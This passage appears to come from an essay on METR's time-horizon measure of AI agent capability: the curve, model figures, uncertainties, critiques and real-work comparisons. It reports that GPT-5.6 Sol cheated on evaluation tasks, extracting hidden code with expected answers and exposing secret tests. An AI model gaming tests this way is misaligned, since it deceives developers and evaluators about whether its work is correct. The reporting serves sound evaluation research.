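3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

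If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the horizon, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half. The 80% horizon, which METR also publishes, is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/β). With β = 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours. With β = 0.6, it is only about 1 hour 11 minutes. The choice of success rate therefore matters a great deal to anyone who has to rely on the agent.

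A 12-hour horizon measures task difficulty in hours of human work, not how long the agent runs. According to METR's page, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon would be the same if the agent finished in ten minutes or couldn't tell how long it had been running. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a long task, because a developer could give them to a thousand copies of the model.

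The rise has been very fast. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these figures, apart from the last, which comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*:

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | About 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | About 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | About 3 hours |
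| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours |

The highest values are the least certain. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, leaving few that could show where it fails. In March 2026, METR changed its figures after correcting a mistake in how it fitted the curves. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder.

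The method gave no usable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. In its June evaluation, METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same kind of harness, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon ranges from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats the runs in which the model cheated.

The trend in time horizons is more secure than any single horizon estimate. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend to include uncertainty in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts as well as successful ones raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

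METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgment. When models had to design new tests for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

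### What makes a long task hard

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) suggests that agents fail on longer tasks because they struggle to complete many steps in sequence, even though they often have the skills for each one. This fits the calculation in which a small error rate at every step causes most long runs to fail. If the explanation is right, the time horizon would roughly measure how reliably agents execute tasks.

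Random slips explain METR's own data only in part. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If slips were the only problem and each task had an even chance of success, six attempts would all succeed on about 1.6% of tasks and all fail on another 1.6%. Differences between tasks must therefore matter a lot, such as whether a task needs knowledge or an idea that the model lacks. Slips could still explain some of the consistent failures if those tasks require many more steps from a model than from a person.

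Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another mismatch between human time and difficulty for models. He reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, although it should rise a lot if every minute of human work adds the same risk of a slip. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

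The tasks also leave out much of what makes time important. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the results reveal almost nothing about real work, and he quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from it. None of the tasks involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. A delivery agent has to deal with all three. Witkin's conclusion goes too far, because completing a 12-hour programming task is a real achievement. But the differences he quotes explain why a model could have a long horizon and still miss a depot's closing time.

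### Measurements from real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in an update with data up to October 2026, estimates how often agents succeeded without help on tasks that the company's own researchers gave them.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents improved quickly but still failed most tasks of a length that METR's results suggest they could handle. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam concludes from such data that METR's chart badly overestimates what agents can do in real work, and that the gap is growing.

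The two sets of figures don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. METR's tasks are self-contained, and METR compares them to work given to a newcomer who knows nothing about the project. Researchers at OpenAI usually know a lot about their project that they may not write down for the agent. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. OpenAI's figures are also its own estimates of how long the work takes a human and whether the agent succeeded. Naam is right, though, that nobody should read METR's hours as hours of ordinary office work.

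At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, 35% of those that involved starting it, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Monitoring seems to require judging elapsed time, which models did badly in tests, because the agent has to check again at the right moment. But training software normally records its progress with timestamps and can raise an alarm when a value looks wrong. An agent with such records may only have to interpret them, and the 79% figure doesn't separate skill at interpreting records from skill at deciding when to check.

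Epoch AI also tested agents on its own work. Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two of them were the strongest on its general index of AI capabilities.

### How software projects keep track

A completed task shows that the whole system could do it, including the harness, the tools and any people who helped. We can't tell which ability was responsible, because nobody has varied the conditions one at a time. The record of a failed run is more useful because it can reveal the first wrong step, as with the early delivery. Even then, someone has to judge whether the agent lacked a fact, forgot it or ignored it.

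Programming makes this especially hard to judge because the tools do much of the tracking. The agent can reread the files at any time to see the current state of the program. Version control saves every earlier version, so the agent can see what changed and undo it. Automated tests show whether the program works. An agent that has lost all memory of its earlier work can recover most of what it needs from these sources within a few minutes, and the files won't change in the meantime unless someone else is editing them.

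The agent still has to keep some history. METR's example of a typical long task is fixing a complex system in which each repair reveals new problems, and understanding those problems requires knowing what has already been tried. Version control may not contain a failed idea that the agent never saved, but the agent can write a note about it in the context or in a file and read it later.

A shop has fewer such supports. Its stock changes without any action by the agent, and no test can show on the day of an order whether it was a good idea. AutoVend rejected impossible instructions, so the agents' mistakes about the warehouse did little immediate harm. But it accepted the order for 80 extra units that nobody was buying, because the order was valid.

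Tests can also accept work that should not pass. In some of METR's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed the contents of the secret tests. A developer who looked only at the final test results could have thought the solution was correct. METR therefore has people review suspicious runs before it counts them. This review is slow, and evaluating a single model takes at least one to two weeks.
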